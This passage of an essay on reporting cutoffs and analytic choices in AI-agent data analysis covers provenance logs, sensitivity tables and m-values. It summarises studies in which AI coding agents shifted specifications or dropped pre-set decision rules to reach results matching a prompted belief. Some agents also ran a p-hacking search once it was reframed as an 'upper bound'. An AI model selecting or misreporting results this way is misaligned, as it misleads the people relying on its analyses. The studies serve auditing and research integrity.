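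The program would be little help with a cutoff statement, which is mostly counts and thresholds. It skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, indices and years, so it would never check the figure of 1,200 messages. The annotators also excluded thresholds as settings, so the measured accuracy doesn't cover them. The simplest way to get counts and thresholds right is to keep the model from typing them.

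### Generating the statement from the executed query

A search tool has the settings it ran with, so the procedure below takes the values from the tool and leaves the agent to explain them.

1. The search tool fills in every default, runs the search, and returns the complete list of settings along with the results. If the agent never set a threshold, the list still shows 0.80 and marks it as a default.
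2. The tool writes the settings, the exact query, the time and the identifier of the snapshot to a log that the agent can read but not change. It numbers every attempt, including those that fail.
3. The tool sorts the IDs of the retrieved records and stores a hash of the list. A hash is a checksum designed so that, in practice, nobody can construct a different list with the same code.
4. Every later step, such as removing duplicates or labelling, records the hash and length of the list it received and of the list it passed on. If a line of the agent's code drops messages with a missing date, the log shows where the count fell.
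5. A template program starts from the reported percentage, follows the hashes back to the search that supplied the records, and copies that search's settings into the statement. The agent adds its reasons, which the statement marks as the agent's own account.
6. A second program opens the snapshot, runs the recorded query and compares the count and the hash. It then recalculates the percentage from the stored labels. The run log goes out with the statement.

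For the billing analysis, the log could look like this:

| Entry | Step | Settings or input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Trial searches | "billing"; "invoice, charge, refund" | Counts only |
| 3 | Search | Complaint query, score ≥ 0.80 (default) | 400 IDs, hash 27b0…c4d8 |
| 4 | Search | Complaint query, score ≥ 0.70 (set by agent) | 1,200 IDs, hash 9f3c…e21a |
| 5 | Labelling, with two repeated batches | List 9f3c…e21a | 1,200 labels, 355 frustrated |
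| 6 | Calculation | Labels from entry 5 | 355 / 1,200 = 29.6% |

The count of 400 can't end up in the wrong place, because the labelling step did not use the list from entry 3. The earlier search still appears in the log, so the agent can't leave it out by forgetting it. No log entry would lead to a percentage that the agent made up, so the template program would have nothing to fill in.

The statement should show the comparison as the software ran it, such as "score ≥ 0.70" or "date > 1 January 2024", so that anyone who knows the intended rule can spot a mistaken strict inequality. Rerunning the recorded query checks only that the count matches the query. If the query contains the wrong inequality, the rerun will produce the same wrong count. For important figures, someone should also rebuild the cohort from the written statement alone.

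Some evidence suggests that designing the records in advance helps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a research system that specifies which code, comparisons and files each stage must produce. Across several tasks, their audit found that between 3.6 and 16.7 per cent of the system's claims either contradicted the records or could not be checked. Three other systems had higher rates, but most of the difference came from claims that could not be checked, so the records seem to have done more to make claims checkable than to make them accurate.

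### Formats for recording where a figure came from

Computer scientists call a record of how data came about its provenance. The most widely used format for such records is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. As *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains, PROV has three core classes: entities (pieces of data), activities (processes), and agents (the people or software responsible for the activities). In the billing example, the snapshot and the list of 1,200 IDs are entities, the search is an activity, and the language model is an agent. The manager is also an agent, because PROV uses the word more broadly than AI researchers do. *PROV-AGENT* extends the format to workflows in which AI agents choose the steps.

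*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, sorts the relations that such a record needs by how well PROV already covers them. PROV's relations for using, generating and deriving can be kept unchanged. For example, the search used the snapshot and generated the list, and the percentage derives from the labels. PROV has a weaker form of other relations, such as invalidating, which the billing log would need to show that the search at 0.70 replaced the one at 0.80. PROV has no direct way to express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because that depends on comparing what the two mean. A complete provenance record could therefore prove that 355 of 1,200 retrieved messages express frustration, but a person or another model would still have to judge whether that supports a sentence about "billing messages".

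### Where the record runs out

A run log normally covers one session. If an analyst tries the question in three chats on Monday and opens a new one on Tuesday for the report, Tuesday's log will be accurate but show only one complete run. The company can instead log searches at the archive, under the name of the person who started them. That would record Monday's attempts, unless the analyst had exported the messages and searched the copy.

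The log may also no longer exist, or the company may never release it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, found that 83 per cent of them release their code but only 38 per cent release random seeds and run traces. Even an available log may not be genuine. When Luo and colleagues planted data leakage in finished projects, they edited the logs to match, and anyone with write access could do the same to conceal a fault. To make such edits detectable, each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that removing or changing an entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain from that point, so the company should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party.

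When the records are private, only an auditor with access can do the recalculation. A published hash shows only that the company settled on a particular list by a particular date. If the IDs are short customer numbers and the list has only a few entries, an outsider could work out the list by trying likely combinations until one produced the same hash. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation prevents this.

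Length may be the most common obstacle to checking. An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code, which few readers will check. Automated checks can also fail: Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program finished on 102 of the 135 submissions, and 31 of the others exceeded its time or storage limits. Another language model can read the transcripts, as in Bertran and colleagues' study, but the verdict depends on which model is used and how it is run. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 submissions, it passed 12 on research integrity, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six.

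*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests logging in tiers, with lightweight identifiers and hashes for most files and fuller evidence for selected claims. The proposal includes a program to compare a report's numbers with the logs, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that nobody had built or tested it. For the billing report, the selected claims would be the percentage, the number of messages and the change of threshold. A reviewer could check those against six log entries and open the full transcript only if one of them looked wrong.

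## Why stating a cutoff does not stop it being chosen for its result

Suppose the manager wants to convince the board that the billing system needs replacing. She has the agent search at thresholds of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, which gives estimates of 45, 30 and 15 per cent. She takes the 45 per cent to the board with a cutoff statement for that search. Every entry in the statement is true, and anyone who reruns the search on the same snapshot will get the same 400 messages and the same checksum. The statement also looks better than one for the 30 per cent estimate would, because 0.80 is the software's default and all 400 messages are about billing. But the true figure is 25 per cent, and she chose the estimate furthest from it.

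A cutoff statement gives the cutoff an analyst used but leaves out what she found with the others she tried. The run log would show the other two searches only if she ran all three in one session. Otherwise, no reader could tell her report from one by someone who accepted the default and searched once.

### How often chance alone produces a finding

One way to measure the damage from repeated attempts is to count false positives, which are test results that signal a difference where there is none. The usual significance level, α, is 0.05, so a single test of a difference that doesn't exist has a 5 per cent chance of producing one. If an analyst runs k independent tests, each avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, and all of them do so with probability (1 − α)^k. Therefore:

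chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)^k

For ten tests at the usual level, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. For 20 tests it is 64 per cent.

Suppose the customers of two products are equally frustrated, and the agent tests for a difference between them at ten similarity thresholds. If the strictest cohort has 100 messages and each step adds 100 more, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 per cent, nearly four times the 5 per cent a reader would assume for a single test. The chance would be about 40 per cent if the tests were independent, but each cohort contains all the stricter ones, so a test that found nothing in 900 messages will probably find nothing after another 100. For nested cohorts of n and N messages, the correlation between the two test statistics is about √(n/N), which is 0.95 for cohorts of 900 and 1,000.

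The correlation between the tests weakens when the cohort grows quickly. Three tests on 400, 1,200 and 4,000 messages give a false-positive rate of about 12.5 per cent, slightly below the 14.3 per cent for three independent tests. Cutoffs that produce separate groups, such as one product or one year at a time, do not reduce the rate in this way, because the groups share no messages.

In a classic 2011 account of this problem, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn described how ordinary choices that researchers make and don't report, such as when to stop collecting data or which variables to adjust for, raise the rate of false positives above the nominal 5 per cent. More recent simulated rates come from the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for auditing this kind of search. The documentation is not peer-reviewed, so its figures are a rough guide. With no true effect in the data,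 choosing among subgroups gave a significant result in 21 per cent of simulations, stopping data collection at a convenient moment in 19 per cent, and choosing which outliers to exclude in 13 per cent. Using twelve such strategies in sequence raised the rate to 51 per cent, with each added strategy contributing less.

The package also includes an artificial dataset with no effect and 25,920 specifications that its developers consider defensible. Of these, 1,268 (4.9 per cent) give a significant result, about as many as chance would produce. In repeated simulations, a search that changed one choice at a time, kept any improvement and stopped at the first significant result succeeded 64 per cent of the time, after trying about 25 specifications. An analyst could describe the final specification completely and accurately even though it was chosen for its result.

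The formula accounts only for chance, whereas the manager's three percentages differ mainly because of the complaint-like query. Statisticians can correct for repeated tests by requiring stronger evidence from each one, but that would not help here because, with 400 messages, 45 per cent is far enough from 25 per cent to pass almost any test.

### Choosing without searching

An analyst can also run a single analysis, report it in full, and still have let the result influence the cutoff. Gelman and Loken (2013) called this the garden of forking paths. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) summarises the idea as analysts making choices they would have made differently with different data, without consciously intending to shape the outcome.

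In the billing analysis, the agent might skim the first page of results and find several angry messages from customers who want refunds for late deliveries. It could reasonably keep them, because a refund is a billing matter, or exclude them, because the complaint is about delivery. But if the messages had been calm, the agent might have been more inclined to see them as irrelevant. The log would contain one search, one rule and one percentage, and the entry "one complete run" in the cutoff statement would be correct.

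In such a case, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate from the formula, because k would have to count analyses the agent would have run on data it never saw. The column for who set each value, and when, helps somewhat, because readers can learn from an entry such as "the agent, after reading the first page of results" that the messages could have influenced the rule.

### Agents with opposite beliefs

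Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief alone can steer an agent's analysis. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: the effect of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief taken from the literature, followed by the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. No persona asked for a particular result.

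Twenty agents per persona worked on each question, all using Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten specifications, looked at the results so far and decided what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 specifications to report.

On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same survey. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, pro- and anti-immigration researchers' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The estimates of agents with opposing personas differed by 2.0 points, or 72 per cent of the human gap. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship, a gap of 0.8 points remained, which must have come from the agents' choices. The gap in statistical significance,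 measured by the Z statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error), was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the researchers. On the other three questions, the agents also split along the lines of their beliefs.

In the full logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their estimates moved apart over the next nine rounds, as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and further apart when each picked its final report. For example, an anti-immigration agent found that simple regressions linked immigration with lower welfare support and treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support. A pro-immigration agent got essentially the same result, suspected that other differences between countries explained it, and planned to add more controls. Either response would look normal in a published paper, but an agent that doubts only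 the results that contradict its belief will tend to end up with one that supports it.

The choice of immigration measure also affected the results. Specifications based on the number of immigrants already living in a country tended strongly to produce negative estimates, while those based on new arrivals tended to produce positive ones. The odds of using new arrivals were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones.

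Miao and colleagues then gave reviewers a structured summary of each final analysis, including its sample restrictions, variables and statistical model. This was close to a test of disclosure, because the reviewers had an accurate description of the chosen specification but no information about the other 99. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86 per cent), and the gaps described above come only from those 137. The pass rates of opposing personas did not differ significantly. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78 per cent).

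A pass in this review is a fairly weak endorsement, because the review checked only for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and the human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly. Stricter reviewers might have rejected more analyses, but they had no obvious reason to reject more from one side than the other.

A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per specification. A human team that wanted 100 specifications would have needed someone with the time and skill to write them. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, likewise argues that agents in economics make it fast and cheap to search through specifications and widen the range of choices that readers never see.

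### When the prompt asks for support

Bertran and colleagues told some agents whether the hypothesis was plausible and told others to look for evidence supporting it. Their 4,946 runs covered three datasets, four models from 2025 and five personas, each set by a different prompt. One prompt was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. A fourth asked the agent to stay within conventional practice while looking for specifications that supported the hypothesis. The last openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

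The agents declared the hypothesis supported in the smallest share of runs with the sceptical persona and the largest share with the p-hacking one. The difference was 34 percentage points for a question about television news and political views, and 66 points for a trial of AI tools for programmers.

The AI auditor in this study had far more information than the reader of a cutoff statement. It read the whole transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results, and scored the run on 13 aspects of method. It passed 67 per cent of the runs. It caught much of the deliberate searching, rejecting 53 and 57 per cent of runs with the two personas that sought confirmation, compared with between 21 and 23 per cent with the first three personas. But the persona still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed. An auditor who rejects bad methods one run at a time cannot tell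 whether somebody requested 50 sound runs and kept the one they liked.

Agents sometimes refuse to search for a result, depending on how the user words the request. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, the experiment included 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and that the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. They complied when the request asked for an upper bound on the effect, which presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The agents then systematically tried alternative specifications, and the estimates rose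 most where the research design left the most room for choice.

It is legitimate to ask for an upper bound, provided that the report describes it as the largest of many estimates. But copying the number into a paper as the main result does harm. A manager who knows no statistics could do the same by asking the agent how high the share of frustrated messages could reasonably be and then quoting the answer as the share.

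### A verdict can change while the estimates stay the same

The sentence that interprets the numbers can also change, and readers can learn very little about that from a cutoff statement. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration question to separate the interpretation from the numbers. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under three prompts. The first was neutral, and the second told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched that hypothesis. The table shows how many runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

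| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Under the third prompt, the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 10 to 90 per cent, but its estimates changed little. The average share of estimates that were negative and significant rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

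Most of the change came from leaving out the rule for reaching a verdict. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included an explicit rule, such as requiring a significant negative effect in at least four of six outcomes. With the third prompt, only eight plans did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule set in advance fell from ten to two. The agent openly weakened a rule less often, in three runs. In one of these, it reached a verdict of support because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction, a standard it introduced after seeing the estimates.

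A rule of this kind is a cutoff on results instead of records. In the billing analysis, the manager may want to know whether customers are "unusually frustrated", and 30 per cent could be unusual or normal depending on the comparison. If nobody set the standard for "unusual" before the search, the agent can disclose every sample setting correctly and still call the figure unusual or normal to suit the reader.

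Balani and Panda tested how a model describes results without having it do the analysis. They gave it fixed summaries of results with one of four instructions and collected 480 responses. When the model was told to be brutally critical, 97 per cent of its responses to a genuine effect wrongly cast doubt on it. When it was told to look hard for signs of significance in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 responses misdescribed the result. Unexpectedly, most refused to claim a positive effect and instead called the result a credible finding of no effect, which the small study could not support either.

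Only five of the 480 responses made a result look better than it was. Another language model judged the responses. The critical prompt had also told the model to ignore anything favourable, so the 97 per cent partly measures how well the model followed instructions. Still, the experiment suggests that asking for good news does less damage when the numbers are already fixed and the model has nothing to search.

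### Why a stated belief moved some agents and not others

These results conflict on how easily an agent's estimates move. Miao and colleagues found that a short statement of belief produced large differences. Alizadeh and colleagues studied the same question with largely the same survey data, but when they gave two agents an anti-immigration belief, the average estimate barely changed for either. The small rise in supportive verdicts could have been chance. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between the personas that called the hypothesis plausible and those that called it implausible.

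Part of the explanation may be that the studies made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared results under two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared results under one belief with results under no stated belief. In a larger set of immigration specifications that Miao and colleagues collected and screened for errors, 71 per cent gave a negative estimate. Agents may therefore tend towards negative estimates on this question even without a stated belief, so that an anti-immigration belief changes their results less than a pro-immigration belief does.

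The way the agents worked probably matters more. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 specifications in ten rounds and then pick one. Their opposing agents hardly differed after the first round, so a belief seems to need repeated looks at the results before it has much effect. Alizadeh and colleagues imposed no such procedure, and they averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide a preference for one of them. (It would not hide a shift in verdicts, however, and those did not move much either.)

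Differences between models could also contribute, although Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Codex running on GPT-5.4. Stronger models are not necessarily better at resisting pressure for a particular result. Allen and Peterson gave 14 models simulated data on hospital mergers, with a known correct answer, and added hints about the result that somebody wanted. The models most likely to be right under neutral wording were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can find more ways to analyse the data, and is better at inferring what a user hopes for, has more opportunity to produce that result.

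The form of the request may explain why neutral prompts are fairly safe. The British government's AI Security Institute tested three models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It found almost none when the input was a question, but more when the input was a statement or an expression of belief. This fits the stable estimates that Asher and colleagues obtained with ordinary prompts. The form of the request cannot explain why the estimates from Miao and colleagues' agents shifted and those from Alizadeh and colleagues' agents did not, since both groups of agents received beliefs.

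Most plausibly, a belief distorts results mainly when the agent can search repeatedly and then choose what to report. An experiment could test this by giving the same agents the same beliefs and varying only whether they have to try many specifications and pick one. If this is right, a manager who asks "what share of billing messages express frustration?" and accepts the first answer runs a fairly small risk. A manager who writes that billing is making customers furious, and then sends the agent back several times to "look deeper", is much closer to the conditions Miao and colleagues set up, even though she never asked for a particular number.

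### What a critic can do with a stated cutoff

Disclosure can't prevent this kind of choice, but it makes some cases easier to notice, because an odd value attracts attention. If the software's default is 0.80 and the statement gives a threshold of 0.73, set by the agent after it had calculated a percentage, a careful reader will ask what the result was at 0.75. A date window that starts on 9 March raises a similar question. However, this mainly exposes clumsy choices. Thresholds of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 all look natural, and an analyst who wants a particular result can usually get it with a round number.

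Readers who know the subject can also learn something from the direction in which a choice usually pushes the result. Miao and colleagues trained a program on 4,392 immigration specifications to predict whether a specification would give a positive or negative effect from the description of its choices alone. Given one specification of each kind, it would rank them correctly 92 per cent of the time. Among the most useful predictors were the countries included, which are a sample cutoff like a date window. Miao and colleagues propose a measure, the m-value, of how extreme a result is among the alternatives, because a reader of a single report rarely has thousands of them for comparison. But a reader who knows that complaint-like queries return angry messages first can guess without those alternatives that a strict threshold raises the share of frustrated messages.

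Trying other values is the most useful thing a critic can do. If the manager's statement gives the query, the threshold and the snapshot, a board member with access to the archive can have an agent repeat the search at 0.70 and 0.60 that afternoon. Repeating a search is quick and easy, which helps people check a result as well as hunt for one. Without the threshold, the board member could run a different search and get a different percentage, but the manager could reply that they had measured different things.

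The critic can be selective too. Someone who wants to keep the current billing system could report the 15 per cent from the search with a 0.60 cutoff, and state that cutoff just as accurately. The board would then have two percentages, one three times the other, from the same messages and query. It could see from the two statements that the cutoff accounts for the difference.

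## What to report beyond the one cutoff used

In the billing example, the board saw two percentages because two people with opposite aims searched the same archive. The manager's agent could have shown the board both figures, and several more, with a few minutes of extra computing. A fixed template should require these extra figures, because an analyst who adds them voluntarily can choose which ones to include.

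### Results at neighbouring cutoffs

A sensitivity table shows the same figure at several cutoffs. The table below uses the manager's query and snapshot, but the counts for the two cutoffs in between are invented.

| Threshold | Retrieved | Frustrated | Share frustrated | Share among newly added messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 400 | 180 | 45% | |
| 0.75 | 700 | 255 | 36% | 25% (75 of 300) |
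| 0.70 | 1,200 | 355 | 30% | 20% (100 of 500) |
| 0.65 | 2,200 | 470 | 21% | 12% (115 of 1,000) |
| 0.60 | 4,000 | 585 | 15% | 6% (115 of 1,800) |

The share falls at every step, so the reader can see that the answer depends on the threshold. If all five shares had been within a point of 30 per cent, the exact threshold would have mattered little. In the last column, each batch of newly added messages is calmer than the one before. The table can't show whether the added messages are calm messages about billing or messages about deliveries, so somebody has to read a few dozen of them.

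The agent needs to search only once, at a cutoff of 0.60, because the results include every stricter cohort. It has to label 4,000 messages instead of 1,200, which is little extra work for a language model.

A table of results at several cutoffs can mislead because somebody chooses which cutoffs to include. A manager who prints the results at 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78 would probably get three similar percentages and a false impression of stability. The template could instead require the results for half and for double the number of records, which here means the top 600 and the top 2,400 messages. That rule also works across embedding models, whereas a step of 0.05 can be large for one model and small for another. Even then, stable results show only that the choice of threshold matters little, since every row uses the same complaint-like query.

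### A trend that changed direction with the window

The choice of date window can change the direction of a result as well as its size. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how the price of AI services had changed, after adjusting for the quality of the models on sale. One measure was the price of a completed task, which depends on the price per token (the unit of text that providers charge for) and the number of tokens a model uses. Zhu estimated price changes within overlapping windows of several months and joined them into one series. A longer window uses more data for each estimate but leaves fewer monthly changes to report.

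The abstract of the paper's first version stated that the price per task had stopped falling. That claim came from a seven-month window, which Zhu had selected by a rule stated in advance. The same version disclosed that the price fell over a thirteen-month window, but set that result aside because the window contained only five monthly changes and the rule required twelve.

In the revised version, the price per task more than doubles each year with the seven-month window and falls by about 38 per cent a year with the thirteen-month window. Neither estimate is precise enough to show whether the price rose or fell. The 95 per cent interval for the annual change runs from a fall of 15 per cent to a price nearly six times as high with the seven-month window, and from a fall of 77 per cent to a rise of 86 per cent with the thirteen-month window. Zhu withdrew the original claim. The main problem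 was that the source had measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, and the series applied that number to all earlier months.

Oddly, the revised version describes the thirteen-month window as the pre-specified one. Thirteen months was apparently the standard setting, and the other rule was for series too short for it, so an author could have defended either result as the one planned in advance. Readers of the first version could already see that the direction of the result depended on the window, so they had reason to doubt the abstract before Zhu withdrew the claim.

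### Varying several choices at once

A sensitivity table usually changes one setting. In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues described in 2016, the analyst runs every combination of the defensible choices. For the billing question, three query wordings, five thresholds, two date windows and two ways of counting (by message or by customer) would give 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 percentages.

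Specification-curve analysis, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published in 2020, makes a list of 60 percentages easier to read. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and plots them above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. If the highest billing percentages all came from the complaint-like query, the marks for that query would cluster at one end of the grid.

Analysts used to list the alternatives for a specification curve by hand, which was laborious and limited the curve to choices one person had thought of. Miao and colleagues built a curve of 4,392 immigration specifications from their agents' logs. Adding a separate term for each country, which removes stable differences between countries, lowered the odds of a positive estimate by a quarter, while pooling all the countries raised them by 40 per cent. No single choice determined the sign of the result, so a table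 that varied just one choice would have shown only a small part of the disagreement.

The spread depends on which specifications the analyst includes. Adding ten more wordings of the complaint query would raise the median share of angry messages without adding any evidence. Reporting the results separately for each wording is therefore better than treating the median of the whole curve as the best estimate. The multiverse also contains only messages that at least one of its searches retrieved. If customers often describe billing problems in words that none of the three queries match, all 60 percentages will omit those messages.

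### A labelled sample from below the cutoff

To find out what a search missed, somebody has to read some of the records it rejected. At a threshold of 0.70, the search kept 1,200 messages and rejected 98,800. Suppose the agent draws 1,000 of the rejected messages at random, and a member of staff finds that nine are about billing, two of them frustrated. Then:

missed billing messages ≈ 9 / 1,000 × 98,800 ≈ 890

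About 1,100 of the retrieved messages were about billing, so the estimated recall is 1,100 / (1,100 + 890), or 55 per cent. The sample also gives a better answer to the manager's question. The search found 350 frustrated billing messages, and the two in the sample represent about 198 more, so the estimated share of billing messages that were frustrated is (350 + 198) / 1,990, or about 28 per cent.

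These estimates are rough because the sample contained only nine relevant messages. The number of missed messages could plausibly be between 400 and 1,700, which puts recall between 40 and 73 per cent. The margin of error on the 28 per cent is about 12 percentage points.

The same amount of reading gives a more precise estimate if the agent samples more heavily just below the cutoff, where most of the missed messages are. In the next table, staff read 400 messages from the band between 0.60 and 0.70 and 600 from below 0.60. The agent then scales up each result to the size of its band.

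| Similarity | Messages | Read | About billing | Of those, frustrated | Estimated billing | Estimated frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | 1,200 | All | 1,100 | 350 | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 2,800 | 400 | 114 | 19 | 798 | 133 |
| Below 0.60 | 96,000 | 600 | 1 | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | | | | 2,058 | 483 |

The estimated share is 483 / 2,058, or 23 per cent, with a margin of roughly 5 points. The true figure in the example is 25 per cent. A sensitivity table would have shown the manager that 45 per cent was unreliable, but it would not have given her a better figure. A sample from below the cutoff is therefore probably the most useful addition to a percentage from a retrieved cohort. It can also change a finding substantially, as reading the pairs below the threshold did in Brackin's privacy study.

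Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest band, where one message stands for 160. Even if staff had found no billing messages among the 600, there could still have been up to about 480 in that band. (When a sample of n records contains no cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on their share is about 3/n.)

A person needs a few hours to read 1,000 short messages. A language model could do it in minutes, but even a small error rate can badly distort the estimate when relevant records are rare. If the model mislabels 1 per cent of the other messages as billing messages, it will add about ten false cases to the nine real ones and double the estimate of what the search missed. A person can correct this by checking the 19 messages the model flagged, but that won't recover any billing messages the model overlooked.

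The method also requires access to the rejected records. If a closed search product shows only its top results, the company has to draw the sample from the archive itself.

### The m-value

The m-value (short for multiverse value) that Miao and colleagues propose puts a number on how unusual a reported figure is within a multiverse. For a reported result t₀:

m = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

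Here D is the data, A is an analysis drawn at random from a set of acceptable ones, and T(D, A) is the result of applying A to D. If 3 of the 60 billing percentages are 45 or higher, the m-value of the manager's figure is 2 × 3/60, or 0.10. A p-value instead keeps the analysis fixed and gives the probability of a result at least as extreme in new data if there were no real effect. If the reported analysis was drawn at random from the set, it has a 5 per cent chance of an m-value below 0.05.

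The set of acceptable analyses used to be hard to obtain, because researchers rarely record what they tried and discarded. Miao and colleagues use agents to create it, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Twenty agents per persona each fit about 100 specifications, and the software logs all of them.
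3. A model from another company reviews the specifications and rejects those with major errors.
4. The remaining results form the reference distribution for any claim about the same question and data.

For the immigration question, this produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed. The 60 runs cost about $100 in total. The middle 95 per cent of the agents' effect estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than chance variation in the sample did.

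Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported. Of these m-values, 13.5 per cent were below 0.05, compared with an expected 5 per cent. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40 per cent for the human teams and 16.7 per cent for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

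Another possible explanation is that people use good methods that agents seldom try. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that no agent analysis used. If the agents cover too narrow a range, ordinary human results will look extreme.

A comparison in finance suggests that this could happen. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave an agent running on GPT-5.2 six hypotheses that 164 human teams had already tested on 720 million trades in European share-index futures. Four of the hypotheses required more discretion. To test whether the market became more efficient, for example, an analyst first has to decide how to measure efficiency. For these four, the table shows the width of the range containing the middle 80 per cent of estimates, in percentage points of change per year.

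| Question | 158 agent runs | 164 human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Trading costs (realised spread) | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' trading costs | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 11.5 | 248.5 |

The agents' results were less spread out than the human teams' on all four questions. The difference was mainly in the extremes, since the middle half of the estimates was narrower for the agents on only two of the four. (On one of the simpler questions, the agents' results were much more spread out than the human ones.) The m-value depends on the extremes. For market efficiency, at least a tenth of the human teams reported an estimate below the lowest of the 158 agent runs. If the agent runs were the reference distribution, all of these teams would have an m-value of zero.

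Huang and colleagues traced the narrower spread partly to sample cutoffs. Unlike a fair number of human teams, the agents rarely excluded the opening and closing periods of the trading day or the weeks when contracts settle, and they rarely treated outliers. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. A reference distribution made by agents may therefore be least complete for the choices that a cutoff statement describes.

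The comparison is imperfect because these agents all worked from one neutral prompt, whereas Miao and colleagues used opposing personas and ten rounds of exploration, which should widen the range. Some of the extreme human estimates were also probably mistakes, and Huang and colleagues do not assume that the human results are correct. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference distribution with Codex and GPT-5.4, ranking the human reports by the new m-values gave much the same order as before (a correlation of 0.93), and 93 per cent of the reports stayed on the same side of 0.05. The two agent systems therefore gave similar results, but both could still omit the same human methods.

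Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the prompts, the personas and the harness, which is the software that runs the model as an agent. A report should therefore give all of these along with the m-value. Otherwise the manager could build a reference distribution from complaint-like queries, among which 45 per cent would look ordinary. The correct figure of 25 per cent might even have a low m-value there, because the m-value measures how unusual a result is, not how wrong it is.

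### Choosing the cutoff before seeing the outcome

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by choosing the cutoff before anyone knows what result it gives. In the billing example, the agent could read a sample of messages at each threshold and judge only whether they are about billing. It would then choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90 per cent of the sampled messages are about billing, log the choice with a timestamp, and only then label messages as frustrated or not. The software can enforce this order by blocking the frustration labelling until the log contains a threshold.

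The procedure takes almost no effort and prevents picking a threshold because of the percentage it produces, but it doesn't ensure that the threshold is a good one. This rule would give a threshold of 0.70 and a result of 30 per cent, which is still 5 points too high.

A plan may also fail to anticipate a problem in the data. Zhu registered the plan for the price study after fixing the dataset and before estimating anything. In the first version, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by 52 per cent a year over a period ending in August 2026. Zhu then checked the August figure and found that its prices came from live web pages, while all earlier prices came from archived copies. The median price change among the 203 models with prices in both July and August was zero, so the index fell that month because the source changed. With July as the last month, the decline is 40 per cent a year.

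Zhu chose the new end date after seeing the result, which is what advance planning should prevent. The change is still fairly easy to accept, because the reason for it has nothing to do with the size of the decline, readers can check that reason, and the change weakened the paper's headline finding. (Starting one month later would reduce the decline further, to about 35 per cent a year.) Zhu also discloses the change and reports both periods. An agent that departs from its plan could likewise give the planned figure, the new figure and the reason for the change.

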